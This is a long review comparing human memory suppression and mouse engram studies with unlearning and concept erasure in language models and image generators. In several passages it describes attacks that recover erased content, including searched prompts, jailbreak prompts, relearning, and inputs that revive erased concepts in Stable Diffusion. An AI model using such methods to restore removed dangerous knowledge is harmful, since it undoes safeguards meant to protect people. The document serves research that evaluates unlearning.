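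Ren and colleagues similarly argue that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, cannot truly erase knowledge because the original network is still there. This is true as long as the extra weights stay separate, but engineers can add them to the original weights and release only the sum. In the linear store described earlier, a single small addition of this kind completely removed the old content when that content had only one cue.

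Proponents of this view also cite an experiment in which unlearning worked as well when researchers changed randomly chosen parts of the network as when they changed the parts thought to hold the knowledge. We would expect this if training leaves the knowledge in place and bypasses it, since changes almost anywhere in the network could do that. However, the researchers may have been wrong about where the knowledge was, or it may have been spread throughout the network.

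Fine-tuning may still damage the weights that supply the old answer, since nothing protects them unless they matter for the preserved texts. Only direct measurements of the weights can show how much of the old content remains.

### Methods that were meant to remove knowledge

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by their aim. Some are meant only to suppress the old knowledge, which can stay in the network as long as it doesn't appear in the output. This group includes training on plausible wrong answers and pushing activations towards noise. Other methods are meant to remove the knowledge, mostly by running training in reverse, but Ren and colleagues argue that these also suppress it in practice. On their account, the network learns to recognise forbidden input and responds as if the knowledge were absent.

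Part of their evidence is that the old answers can come back. In many of the experiments, researchers teach a network to answer questions about invented authors, then try to make it forget the answers. Because the authors don't exist, the network can't have learned about them anywhere else. In one experiment, a network made up an answer when it got the whole question but answered correctly when it got only part of it. In another, researchers searched for text that would bring out the old answers when added to a prompt, and recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge without access to the weights. Ren and colleagues also cite experiments in which further training on other material restored the answers.

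Other evidence comes from comparing a network's activations on questions about invented authors it had been trained to forget, authors it was meant to remember, and authors it had never seen. All three sets of questions came from the same source and should have produced similar activations. After unlearning, the activations for remembered and unseen authors were still close together, but those for forgotten authors were far away. If the network had lost its knowledge of the forgotten authors, it should have processed them like the ones it had never seen. The separation also tended to be greater where unlearning seemed more successful.

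When researchers put a forbidden question next to an ordinary one, the network often failed to answer the ordinary one too. Destroying facts about one author shouldn't stop a network from answering a question about another, so the forbidden question seems to have triggered a general failure to answer. Hong and colleagues swapped activations and restored weights in unlearned networks, and found that fine-tuning had mainly changed how the networks produced their output rather than the knowledge they stored.

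Ren and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the training objective. Reversed training also penalises harmless words such as "The author of", so it in effect trains the network to make errors whenever the forbidden topic comes up. Networks keep more of their other abilities when the questions they must still answer are phrased like the forbidden ones, presumably because practice on the permitted questions repairs the damage to the shared words.

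The activations are weaker evidence than they first appear, because they show only that the network still recognises the questions, which it might do without storing the answers. Similarly, a person can remember being told to forget something without remembering what it was.

Recovered answers are better evidence, although this depends on how researchers obtain them. Some attacks leave the prompt's words alone and alter the numbers that represent them inside the network. Ren and colleagues report that these attacks can make a network produce facts it never learned, so their success doesn't show that old knowledge survived. The experiment with partial questions avoids this problem because removing words from a question can't supply the answer.

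Ren and colleagues acknowledge that there is no conclusive test for removal. Their evidence shows that reversed training often leaves some knowledge behind, but not that all of the knowledge remains. The search for revealing prompts failed to recover 46% of the forgotten knowledge. That knowledge may have been removed, or a better prompt may have recovered it.

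## Whether the old content answers to a different cue

Redirection trains a person or a network on particular cues. For example, someone practises thinking of "snorkel" when they see the word "beach", or engineers fine-tune Llama 2 on passages from the Harry Potter novels. Researchers can test whether the old content remains by trying to retrieve it with a cue that was not used in training.

### What a second cue can tell apart

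In the two-step account of recall described earlier, a cue has to lead to the memory, and the memory has to supply the word. Suppose "beach" leads people to their memory of "Africa" 90% of the time, another cue does so 60% of the time, and the memory always supplies the word. If practice weakens the link from "beach" so that it leads to the memory only 70% of the time, recall with "beach" falls from 90% to 70%, and recall with the other cue stays at 60%. If practice instead damages the memory so that it supplies the word only 80% of the time, recall falls with both cues, from 90% to 72% with "beach" and from 60% to 48% with the other cue.

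Nardo and Anderson (2024), in *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, describe two ways to find a second cue. The first is to use a hint related in meaning, such as "folder" and the letter F for "file". People could guess "file" from this hint without remembering it. Such guesses also help with baseline words, so they don't create a gap between baseline and suppressed words, though they may hide one. The second is to teach two unrelated cues for the same word at the start, such as "type" and "rest" for "file". People then suppress "file" only when they see "type", and later try to recall it from "rest", which gives them nothing to guess from.

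A new cue may not be fully independent of the old one. Camp and colleagues found that people recalled more words from independent cues if they had memorised the original cues well. They may have used the new cue to recall the old one, and the old one to recall the word. If people did this a third of the time, a 15-point drop in recall with the old cue would cause a 5-point drop with the new one, even if the memory was undamaged. In Tomlinson and colleagues' model, people learn a competing response to the memory itself, which can also prevent them from recalling an undamaged memory with either cue. Forgetting with an independent cue is therefore stronger evidence that the memory itself was damaged if the same experiment includes people, or words, for which only the link between the old cue and the word should have weakened.

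### Seeing a substitute and recalling one

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Cue-independent forgetting by intentional suppression*, made this comparison in an experiment separate from the later one with word puzzles. Thirty-one people at Peking University learned 24 words, each with two unrelated cues, such as "earring" with both "wisdom" and "gardener". They studied until they got at least 22 of the 24 words right with each set of cues.

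The next phase used only one cue of each pair, here "wisdom". For eight of the words, the cue appeared with a new partner, such as "skating", and people memorised the new combination. For another eight, the cue appeared alone, and people had to keep the old word out of mind without thinking of anything else. They did each task 12 times per word. The last eight words got no training and served as the baseline.

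Learning "skating" as a new partner for "wisdom" made people worse at recalling "earring" from "wisdom" but had no detectable effect on recalling it from "gardener". Suppressing the old word made them worse with both cues. Averaged over the two cues, they recalled 13 percentage points fewer of the suppressed words than of the baseline items. Wang and colleagues also found that, among the words people failed to recall from the trained cue, a larger share were missing with the other cue too after suppression than after learning a new partner.

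This is good evidence that people who saw "gardener" did not go back to "wisdom" to find "earring". If they had, the words with new partners should also have been harder to recall from "gardener".

The experiment is weaker evidence that learning a new partner for a word leaves the old memory unharmed. People had eight seconds to suppress each word and only four to study each new pair. The researchers also told them to wait for an impulse to recall the old word before suppressing it, but gave no such instruction for the new pairs. "Earring" may therefore have come to mind less often while people were memorising "skating". With eight words per condition, a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed, and the test of whether the pattern of forgetting differed between the two cues only just reached statistical significance.

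Del Prete, Hanczakowski and colleagues reported in *Inhibitory effects of thought substitution in the think/no-think task* (2015) that thinking of something else can cause forgetting even when memory is tested with an independent cue. Their 62 volunteers learned 36 pairs until they could recall every one. Half the cues were real Italian words, and the other half were made-up words such as "elota". When a cue appeared in red, people had to think of anything that came to mind except its partner. They did this 12 times per cue. In the final tests, they saw the first letter of the answer with either the original cue or an independent one, which was a short definition of the answer. The definition for "computer" was "Used to surf the Internet".

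People recalled fewer of the avoided words than of the baseline items when the cues were real words, whether they were tested with the original cues or with the definitions. They showed no forgetting on either test when the cues were made-up words, probably because a meaningless cue brings few other thoughts to mind. In a second experiment, people reported an average of 5.1 substitutes for the six real words they saw in red, but only 1.3 for the six made-up ones. People saw both kinds of cue equally often and had the same instruction for both, so the forgetting seems to depend on having a substitute to think of.

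The second experiment, with 48 people, also varied how well they knew the pairs. Half moved on once they could recall 50% of the pairs, and the other half had to reach 100%. With the original cues, the two groups forgot similar amounts. With the definitions, forgetting was 14% in the group that had learned all the pairs and 2% in the other group. Del Prete and colleagues conclude that a well-learned word comes to mind more strongly and so has to be inhibited before people can recall the substitute instead.

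The contrast between 14% and 2% is based on very little data. Each group had 24 people, with six words per person in the relevant condition, so 14% is less than one word per person. The interaction behind the contrast would arise by chance almost 5% of the time.

The explanation from learning also doesn't fit every experiment. It does fit a 2009 experiment by Bergström and colleagues, in which people learned pairs to 50%, then used substitutes, and showed forgetting only with the original cues. But Benoit and Anderson found forgetting with independent cues, although they also required only 50%, according to del Prete and colleagues. Wang's participants knew at least 92% of the pairs, and learning new partners didn't make them worse with the second cue.

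Wang and colleagues point instead to what participants did with the substitute. Benoit and Anderson's participants had to recall it every time they saw the cue, whereas Wang's participants only had to study it while it was on the screen. Recalling one of two competing words may require inhibiting the other, which reading a word on the screen does not. This agrees with the earlier finding that recalling "damp", but not rereading it, made "north" harder to recall from a new reminder.

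| Experiment | Old pairs learned to | How people got the substitute | Forgetting with an independent cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergström and colleagues | 50% | Made up their own | No |
| Benoit and Anderson | 50% | Learned it beforehand, then recalled it | Yes |
| del Prete and colleagues, second experiment | 50% | Made up their own | 2% |
| del Prete and colleagues, second experiment | 100% | Made up their own | 14% |
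| Wang and colleagues | 92% | Saw it on the screen with the cue | Not detectable |

Both explanations may be partly right. When tested with independent cues, people who made up their own substitutes forgot the old content only if they knew the old pairs very well. People who had to recall a substitute they had studied forgot even when they knew the old pairs less well, perhaps because recalling one particular word is harder than thinking of whatever comes to mind. But these five results come from small groups and could also differ by chance, and nobody has yet varied both features in one experiment.

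In their meta-analysis, Clark and colleagues found that suppression lowered recall by 5–6% with independent cues, about as much as with the original ones, and lowered recognition by 2–4%. These averages combine all kinds of instructions. As noted earlier, thought substitution caused more forgetting than other instructions with the original cue but less with independent cues. We would expect this pattern if a substitute mostly blocks retrieval from its own cue and damages the old memory slightly, or only under certain conditions.

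The averages may also hide differences in how the studies were run. Wiechert and colleagues found no forgetting with either kind of cue when they ran their experiment over video calls, but Nardo and Anderson report that the same group later found robust forgetting with the identical procedure in a laboratory.

### New questions for the Harry Potter model

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried many new cues on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model soon after its release. They had reviewed 17 earlier works on unlearning and found that most checked only whether a model had stopped giving the unwanted answers and could still do other things. None of them had tested models in other languages.

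They started with Eldan and Russinovich's familiarity score. A model continues a passage about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 judges whether the continuation reveals anything about the books that was not in the passage. A detail found only in the books counts as 1, something typical of their themes counts as 0.2, and anything less counts as 0. The redirected model's average was 77% lower than the original Llama 2's, compared with the 98% drop implied by Eldan and Russinovich's own figures.

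The forgetting carried over to Spanish and Russian. When Lynch and colleagues translated the passages, the redirected model still scored lower than the original. But the original also did much worse in these languages, so there was less knowledge left to find. The researchers also told the original model to act as if it knew nothing about the books. This lowered its score, but not to the level of the redirected model, so the training had a larger effect than the instruction.

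Other conditions brought some of the content back. Jailbreak prompts, which often get around a model's safety training, raised the redirected model's score modestly. The score also rose when the prompt included the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, so the extra text should have worked mainly as a reminder. But a model can still pick up a story's style and themes from such text, and the score partly reflects these.

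Changing the type of question affected the results most. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions about Harry Potter. The redirected model did slightly better than the original when answering in its own words. It did worse when choosing between two answers, but the gap was far smaller than on the familiarity score.

Familiarity depends on producing the special vocabulary of the books, which Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to avoid. A model that only has to write "A" or "B" can use knowledge of the books without producing any of those words. This explains the two-choice result well, but not the answers in the model's own words, many of which presumably included names from the books. The form of the question may matter more for those answers, because the training had used passages of fiction and a direct question about a plot is a different cue.

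The trivia results don't prove that the model kept the text of the novels, since it may have learned the plots from other texts, as Eldan and Russinovich suspected. But where it learned them hardly matters if the question is whether it can still name Harry's friends.

Lynch and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each two-choice question, to test whether the right answer could be found inside the models. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate for the redirected model as for the original, and in both cases more accurate than the original model's own answers. On hard questions, they were somewhat less accurate for the redirected model. The wrong answers in the easy set had less to do with Harry Potter, so a probe might do well there just by detecting which answer sounds as though it belongs in the books. The hard set tests particular facts more directly,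 so the small gap there could reflect some real loss of knowledge.

They then fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books. After training on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the redirected model's familiarity came close to the original model's starting level. The original model also improved and stayed ahead. Because the excerpts teach a model about Harry Potter, this result doesn't show whether the redirected model recovered old knowledge or learned it again, a problem that later relearning studies tried to solve.

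The redirected model had also lost familiarity in four of five neighbouring subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. So the training missed part of its target and changed the model's output on subjects it was supposed to leave alone. A redirect that responds to anything resembling the forbidden topic would produce this combination, and so would partial damage to knowledge that these subjects share.

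### Questions in other words and other languages

Forgetting can also generalise well. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 facts it was unlikely to know already, about events after its release such as Hurricane Helene. They taught each fact through one question in each of ten languages, then tried to make the model forget some of the facts by training on those questions in a single language. None of the six methods they tested redirects to a substitute.

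Rewording the questions brought back almost none of the old content. Each fact had three rewordings that the model never saw in training. On these, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 1.6 points higher than on the questions used for unlearning.

The failure of reworded prompts to revive the forgotten facts is weak evidence that the forgetting was not tied to one cue, because rewording also hurt facts that the model was supposed to keep, in some cases by 20.7 points. The model had learned each fact through a single wording per language, so the rewordings were probably weak cues from the start. The forgotten facts may therefore still be in the model.

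Translation is a harder test, because the model had learned the facts directly in every language. Before unlearning, it answered 70% of the questions exactly right. Afterwards, it got 0.6–3.1% right in the language used for unlearning and 1.2–6.5% in the other nine, depending on the method. Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because the second range is higher. But they also trained a model that never learned these facts, and it got 7.4% right, so on average the unlearned models did no better in the other languages than a model that could only guess.

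Some pairs of languages differ widely from this average. After one method used Bengali questions for unlearning, the model's English answers still scored 0.519 for overlap with the right ones, about two-thirds of the original model's average over all languages. When the same method used English questions, the Bengali score was only 0.009. Researchers who test only one or two languages could therefore find almost complete forgetting or a great deal of surviving knowledge, depending on which languages they choose.

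In languages other than the one used for unlearning, a model trained with one of the methods also lost much of its ability to answer questions about facts it was meant to keep. It gave exact answers to 68% of these questions in the language used for unlearning, but to only 28% in the other languages. The low scores on forbidden facts in the other languages therefore don't show that training removed only those facts.

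Shao and colleagues also tried to make the model forget facts in one language while keeping them in the rest, but no method achieved this. Exact answers in the other languages fell from 76% to at most 12%. If training had only cut the link between questions in one language and their answers, the model should still have been able to answer in the others, so training must have changed something that the languages share. This could be the stored facts, but the model also lost facts it was meant to keep, which suggests that training at least partly damaged a more general ability to answer.

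The contrast with the Harry Potter model may come from how the two models learned the old content. Llama 2 had learned about Harry Potter from novels, reviews, film summaries and discussions, and unlearning covered only some of these contexts. Shao's facts were new to the model and came from a small set of questions, so fewer cues could retrieve them. Forgetting probably generalises more easily when the old content has few other cues. The two experiments also used different models and kinds of training, so the number of cues is only one possible reason.

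### Avoidance and destruction in image generators

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways an image generator might stop drawing a concept. In the first, avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt steers the picture. The word "church" now leads towards something else, but the network may still be able to draw a church from another input. In the second, destruction, the word may still steer the picture towards a church, but the network has become so unlikely to draw one that it draws something similar instead.

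They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator. The targets were ten objects, such as a church and a French horn, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. UCE, the one-step calculation described earlier, redirects the target to a substitute. RECE also calculates its edits, but repeats them to catch inputs that still bring the target back. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the network more widely. The task vector method first trains the network to draw more of the target, then changes the weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. STEREO searches for inputs that revive the target and trains against them.

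Before any editing, an automatic classifier recognised the target in about 78% of the pictures. The table gives the same rate after erasure for the target's ordinary name, for an input that the researchers found by search, and for pictures that the original network began and the edited one finished. The last column shows how often the edited networks drew unrelated concepts recognisably.

| Method | Ordinary name | Input found by search | Picture begun by the original network | Unrelated concepts |
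|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work when they are tested only with the ordinary name. With a better input, the network edited by UCE drew the target almost as often as the original network, while the one edited by gradient ascent still drew it only 0.6% of the time. UCE is also the clearest case of redirection in the table. For this method, at least, most of the old content seems to survive and to need only a different cue.

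Avoidance leaves other concepts nearly intact, but the target remains recoverable. Recovery is much harder after destruction, which also damages many concepts nobody meant to erase. After gradient ascent, the network drew unrelated concepts recognisably only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% after UCE. Making the target harder to recover doesn't always cause proportionally more damage, though. ESD-u did only about one percentage point worse than ESD-x on unrelated concepts, yet the search recovered the target half as often. Changing weights outside the cross-attention layers seems to have affected more of the old content without much extra harm to other concepts.

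An input found by search might itself contain information about how a church looks, so that the network draws one from the input instead of from memory. This probably happens to some degree. But the same kind of search almost never worked on the network trained by gradient ascent, so the input can't be supplying all the information. That network also drew unrelated things badly, so it might have failed because it couldn't follow a detailed input. Such general damage could explain part of the fall from 71.2% to 0.6%, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

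The unfinished pictures are a different kind of cue. The original network ran the first ten of 50 steps, and the edited network ran the rest. Early steps determine much of the layout, so the edited network received part of the old content along with the cue. When the original network ran only five steps, the target appeared in 42.7% of the pictures for UCE and 1.1% for gradient ascent. For STEREO, the rate rose from 3.2% with five steps to 21.2% with ten, so a method that resists searched inputs well can do worse when the cue is an unfinished picture.

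Lu and colleagues also hid part of a finished picture of the target and had each network fill in the gap. The classifier recognised the target in 62–69% of the results for every method, but it judged the whole picture, including the part the network had not drawn. A more informative score measures how well the filled-in area alone matches the target's name. It was 29.5 for the original network, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task vector method, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. The task vector method had done well against searched inputs, yet its network still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The surrounding brushwork may have helped, since a network could continue the swirls without linking them to Van Gogh.

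Even the lowest figures in the table don't establish that the knowledge was removed. Lu and colleagues added extra random noise while the networks generated pictures, which lets a picture differ more from what the network would usually produce. They made several pictures this way and kept the one that best matched the target. On average, this revived the target in 21.9% of cases for UCE, 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. But in some cases it produced a church from networks trained by gradient ascent or STEREO after the searches for a better input had failed.

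## What can be read inside brains and networks

A cue may fail to bring out the old content simply because it is the wrong cue. Researchers can look inside the brain or network instead, but what they can find depends on whether they examine activity or the stored memory trace. Brain scans and linear probes both record activity while a person or a network processes a cue, so they can miss a memory that the cue doesn't reach. Experiments on the brain cells that carry a memory, or on a network's weights, examine the trace more directly.

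### Detecting scenes in a brain scan

*Suppression weakens unwanted memories via a sustained reduction of neural reactivation* (2022) tested whether suppressed memories stay weaker when people later try to recall them. Meyer and Benoit scanned 33 people who had learned to associate 48 everyday objects with unpleasant scenes, such as accidents and injuries. Each object resembled a minor detail of its scene, such as a doll in the corner of a room.

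Participants first recalled every scene from its object and rated the memory's vividness from 1 to 5. They then used direct suppression on 16 of the scenes, ten times each, and recalled another 16 equally often, while the last 16 served as the baseline. Afterwards they recalled and rated all the scenes again.

To measure how strongly a scene came back, Meyer and Benoit trained a classifier for each person. The person looked at unpleasant scenes and at versions so distorted that nothing was recognisable, and the classifier learned to tell the two apart from brain activity. It multiplies the activity $x_i$ at each point in the scan by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

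$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The classifier was right about 80% of the time on pictures held back from training. Meyer and Benoit then used it to score each attempt to recall a scene. A high score $s$ means that the brain is active in much the same way as when the person sees a scene. A linear probe calculates its score the same way, using a network's activations.

The table gives effect sizes for the drop in vividness and scene activity between the two recall tests. It includes a second group of 29 people who did the task without a scanner. The parahippocampal cortex helps people remember scenes.

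| Measure | Suppressed scenes | Baseline scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness, scanned group | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| Vividness, second group | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Scene activity across the brain | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Scene activity in the parahippocampal cortex | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Suppressed memories clearly became less vivid. The evidence on brain activity is weaker, because differences this large between suppressed and baseline scenes would arise by chance 3–5% of the time. People whose memories faded more also tended to lose more scene activity in the right parahippocampal cortex (correlation 0.46, plausible range 0.08 to 0.76).

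The classifier detects that someone is remembering a scene, but not which one. So Meyer and Benoit also compared the activity pattern for each memory before and after suppression. For baseline scenes, the two patterns resembled each other more than they resembled the patterns for other scenes. This effect was smaller for suppressed scenes, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The study thus doesn't establish that suppression damaged what distinguishes one memory from another.

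Even a clear loss of scene activity would not show that the trace was damaged. Participants saw the same objects during suppression and in the final test. If the doll no longer brought the memory to mind, or if people habitually stopped themselves from recalling the scene when they saw it, less of the scene would come back even from an intact trace. The inhibition argument predicts the same result, so a scan during recall from an independent cue would be more informative. These findings may also not apply to substitutes, since participants had no other thought to retrieve.

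### Switching on the cells that carry a memory

In experiments on mice, researchers can bypass the cue. They give the mice genes that make brain cells sensitive to light if the cells are active during a chosen period, such as while the mouse learns something. Later they switch those cells on again by shining light into the brain through a thin fibre.

In 2015, neuroscientists at MIT used this method to study amnesia in mice. They gave mice electric shocks in a chamber, then injected some of them with a drug that stops cells from making the new proteins that new memories need in order to last. The next day, the drugged mice froze in fear much less than untreated mice in the same chamber. A day later, the researchers put both groups in a different chamber and used light to switch on the labelled cells. Both groups froze about equally while the light was on. Back in the original chamber the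 following day, the drugged mice still showed little fear, so the light had revealed the memory without restoring normal access to it.

Light did not make mice freeze if they had never been shocked. It also had no effect if the researchers had kept the memory from forming properly by silencing another part of the hippocampus during the shocks.

Learning normally strengthens the connections that bring signals into the labelled cells, but in drugged mice these connections were no stronger than those of neighbouring cells. The labelled cells were still more likely than other cells to connect to labelled cells in the next brain area. The researchers suggest that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while the strengthened connections help ordinary cues retrieve it. If they are right, a memory can survive the loss of one physical change that came with learning.

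*Adaptive Expression of Engrams by Retroactive Interference* (Autore, O'Leary and colleagues, 2023) examines forgetting caused by later learning, which is closer to redirection. Mice explored a pair of identical objects in one box and, an hour later, a different pair in another box. The next day they returned to the first box and found one object of each kind. A mouse that remembers which objects belong there spends longer on the one that is out of place. Mice that had no second session did so, but the others explored both objects equally. In the mice that had forgotten, fewer of the cells labelled in the first box became active during this test, and cells labelled in the second box became active instead, as expected if old and new memories compete.

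Autore and colleagues then took mice that had been through both sessions, put them in a neutral box with the original objects for five minutes, and used light to switch on the cells for the first box. Soon afterwards, these mice could again tell which object was out of place, while mice that saw the objects without the light could not.

The mice explored the objects while the light revived their memory of the box, so they might have learned the pairing again. This seems unlikely, because five minutes with the objects in the real box was too short to teach the pairing to mice that had never learned it. The same five minutes did bring the memory back in mice that had forgotten it, if they were tested within minutes.

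A version with shocks avoids the problem, because the mice received no shocks while the light was on. Spending two hours in a stimulating cage after the shocks made mice less afraid of the place where they had received them. Light brought the fear back equally well in 12 mice that had been in the cage and 12 that had not.

When activated by light, the labelled cells can still produce the learned behaviour, so at least part of the memory trace has survived. But the labels mark which cells belonged to the memory, and an ordinary cue would have to activate those cells without them, so the result doesn't show that an experience could bring the memory back. Freezing is also too simple a response to show how much detail remains.

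Still, memories can survive in this sense for a long time. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) describes mice that received shocks at 17 days old and forgot them as they grew up. At 63 days, shining light on the cells labelled in infancy made the mice freeze.

Other experiments suggest that forgetting can change the memory trace. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) cites a study in which the growth of new brain cells gradually made the labelled cells less specific, so mice became afraid of other places too. An, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, found that new experiences soon after learning reorganised the group of cells carrying a memory, and that the mice then forgot it. Later experiences affected only the edge of the group and did not cause forgetting. This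 suggests that competition can damage a fresh memory more easily than a settled one, which is the kind a substitute usually competes with.

### Finding a concept in a network's weights

Researchers can read every weight in a network, but they need to know which ones matter. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched for individual concepts in Llama 2 and OLMo, two language models with 7 billion weights each. They looked at the part of each layer whose output is a weighted sum:

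$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

Each $v_j$ is a fixed list of weights and so belongs to the trace, while $m_j$ is a number that depends on the prompt and so counts as activity. Multiplying $v_j$ by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into word scores shows which words $v_j$ promotes. For one $v_j$, the top entries included "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

Each model has 352,256 of these lists. Hong and colleagues dropped 30% of them automatically, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top words of each remaining list expressed one concept, and picked the clearest by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen list and kept the list only if the model's answers about its concept changed a lot while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 "concept vectors".

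They then tried to make the models forget these concepts with existing methods, and also damaged the concept vectors directly. The table shows some results for Llama 2. The first column of figures measures how similar a vector's top 200 words remained. The other columns compare the model's answers with its original ones. In every column, 1 means no change.

| Method | Top words of the vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
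|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse training | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Training on preferred answers | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU (pushing activations towards noise) | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT (calculated edit towards an empty answer) | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Direct damage to the vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The first three methods drastically changed the model's answers about the concept but barely changed the vectors. They changed answers about other concepts nearly as much, so much of their effect was probably general damage. MEMIT, which comes closest to redirection, changed the vectors more. Directly damaging a single vector was far more selective, but the model's answers about the concept still partly matched the original ones, so other weights must hold some of the same knowledge.

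For ten concepts, Hong and colleagues also measured how strongly ordinary questions and jailbreak prompts activated the vectors. On ordinary questions, the average $m_j$ was 2.50 in the original Llama 2 and 1.42 after training on preferred answers. One kind of automatically generated jailbreak raised it to 2.92 in the trained model and 4.02 in the original, so the jailbreak didn't specifically undo the training. But it activated the vectors in the trained model more strongly than ordinary questions did in the original, which is strong evidence that the training had reduced access to the vectors without removing them.

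The benchmark covers only concepts whose vectors are easy to find, and only one part of each layer. Unlearning may have damaged other weights that help store the same knowledge. Hong and colleagues consider changing the concept vectors necessary for removal but don't claim it would be enough.

### Networks in which linear probes find little

Gandikota, who led the work on UCE, later helped develop a method that seems to remove much more. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, call it Erasure of Language Memory, or ELM. Like the Harry Potter method, it calculates what a less knowledgeable model would write, but it does so by comparing two prompts. One introduces a dangerous text as the work of an expert in bioweapons, and the other as the work of a novice. The new probability of each word $x$ is

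$$P_{\text{erased}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.2, which rises to 0.4 with the expert prompt and falls to 0.1 with the novice prompt. If $\eta$ is 1, its probability drops to 0.2 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.05, before the method rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to give these probabilities without either prompt.

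The unlearning method ELM lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on questions about dangerous biology from 64.4% to 29.7%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 56.6%. On four-choice questions about Harry Potter, Llama 2 scored 66.4% before any unlearning, 38.3% after ELM, and 58.6% after Eldan and Russinovich's redirection.

Gandikota and colleagues also trained linear probes on the model's activations to pick the right answers to the biology and hacking questions. After ELM, the probes did little better than chance at every layer. This is better evidence of removal than wrong answers alone, because a probe could have found the right answer even if the model had learned not to give it.

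But the probes did equally badly after RMU, the method that had left Hong's concept vectors almost unchanged. The two studies used different models and concepts, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both results could occur if the early layers no longer recognise the topic and later layers therefore never look up the facts. No activation would then contain the facts, even though the weights that store them are intact. The same could be true of ELM, which trains only early layers. On dangerous texts, it made the activations in those layers unusually large or small, while activations in later layers looked normal. Probes, like Meyer and Benoit's brain scans, can therefore detect a memory only if the cue reaches it. Gandikota and colleagues warn that their tests may miss knowledge that remains.

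### When a probe learns the answer itself

A linear probe may also be too simple to find knowledge that is there. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a stronger probe. They copied a model's last step, which turns activations into words, and trained the copy to write answers from an earlier layer's activations. They used this probe on models that had supposedly forgotten facts about invented authors, recent news and dangerous biology. In most cases, including after RMU, it recovered more than the models' own answers revealed.

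One test question was what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer was 2005. After three different unlearning methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the probe produced 2005 from a slightly earlier layer each time.

A probe this powerful might have learned the answers during its own training. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained it on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the remaining 20%, so it could not have memorised the test answers. But the questions about invented authors covered only 20 people, and what the probe learned from one question could help it answer another about the same author. It could also have learned what kind of answer is usually right, as Lynch and colleagues' probes may have done on the easy Harry Potter questions. Training the same probe on a network that never had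 the knowledge would show how well the probe can do without it.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, designed a test that makes this kind of learning less useful. They trained a linear probe to recognise the activations that several memorised passages produce, then tested it on a memorised passage left out of its training. Recognising the words of the earlier passages doesn't help with the new one, so the probe has to detect something common to memorised text in general. It succeeded on every model they tested.

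The signal remained after five published unlearning methods and after weight editing. It remained even after training a model to imitate one that had never memorised the text, which is also the idea behind the Harry Potter method. But the signal shows only that the model processes the passage as memorised text. The model might still do this after losing many of the words, much as a person can recognise a poem without being able to recite it.

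### Information that the network does not use

A probe can also find information that has no effect on what the network writes. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove this using the last step of a language model. Suppose two words have scores of 3 and 1, and so probabilities of 88% and 12%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference. So if moving an activation along some direction $v$ changes every word's score by the same amount, information stored along that direction has no effect on the output.

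In practice the scores might not all move by exactly the same amount. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest deviation from an equal shift, then under the assumptions of the proof

$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The left side measures how much the next word, $Z$, reveals about the forgotten content, $S$, given the text so far, $C$. On the right, $\mu_S$ is the activation's average position along $v$ for each possible value of $S$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing about the content, however clearly the activation encodes it. This proves that a network can hide content without removing it, but not that unlearning usually works this way.

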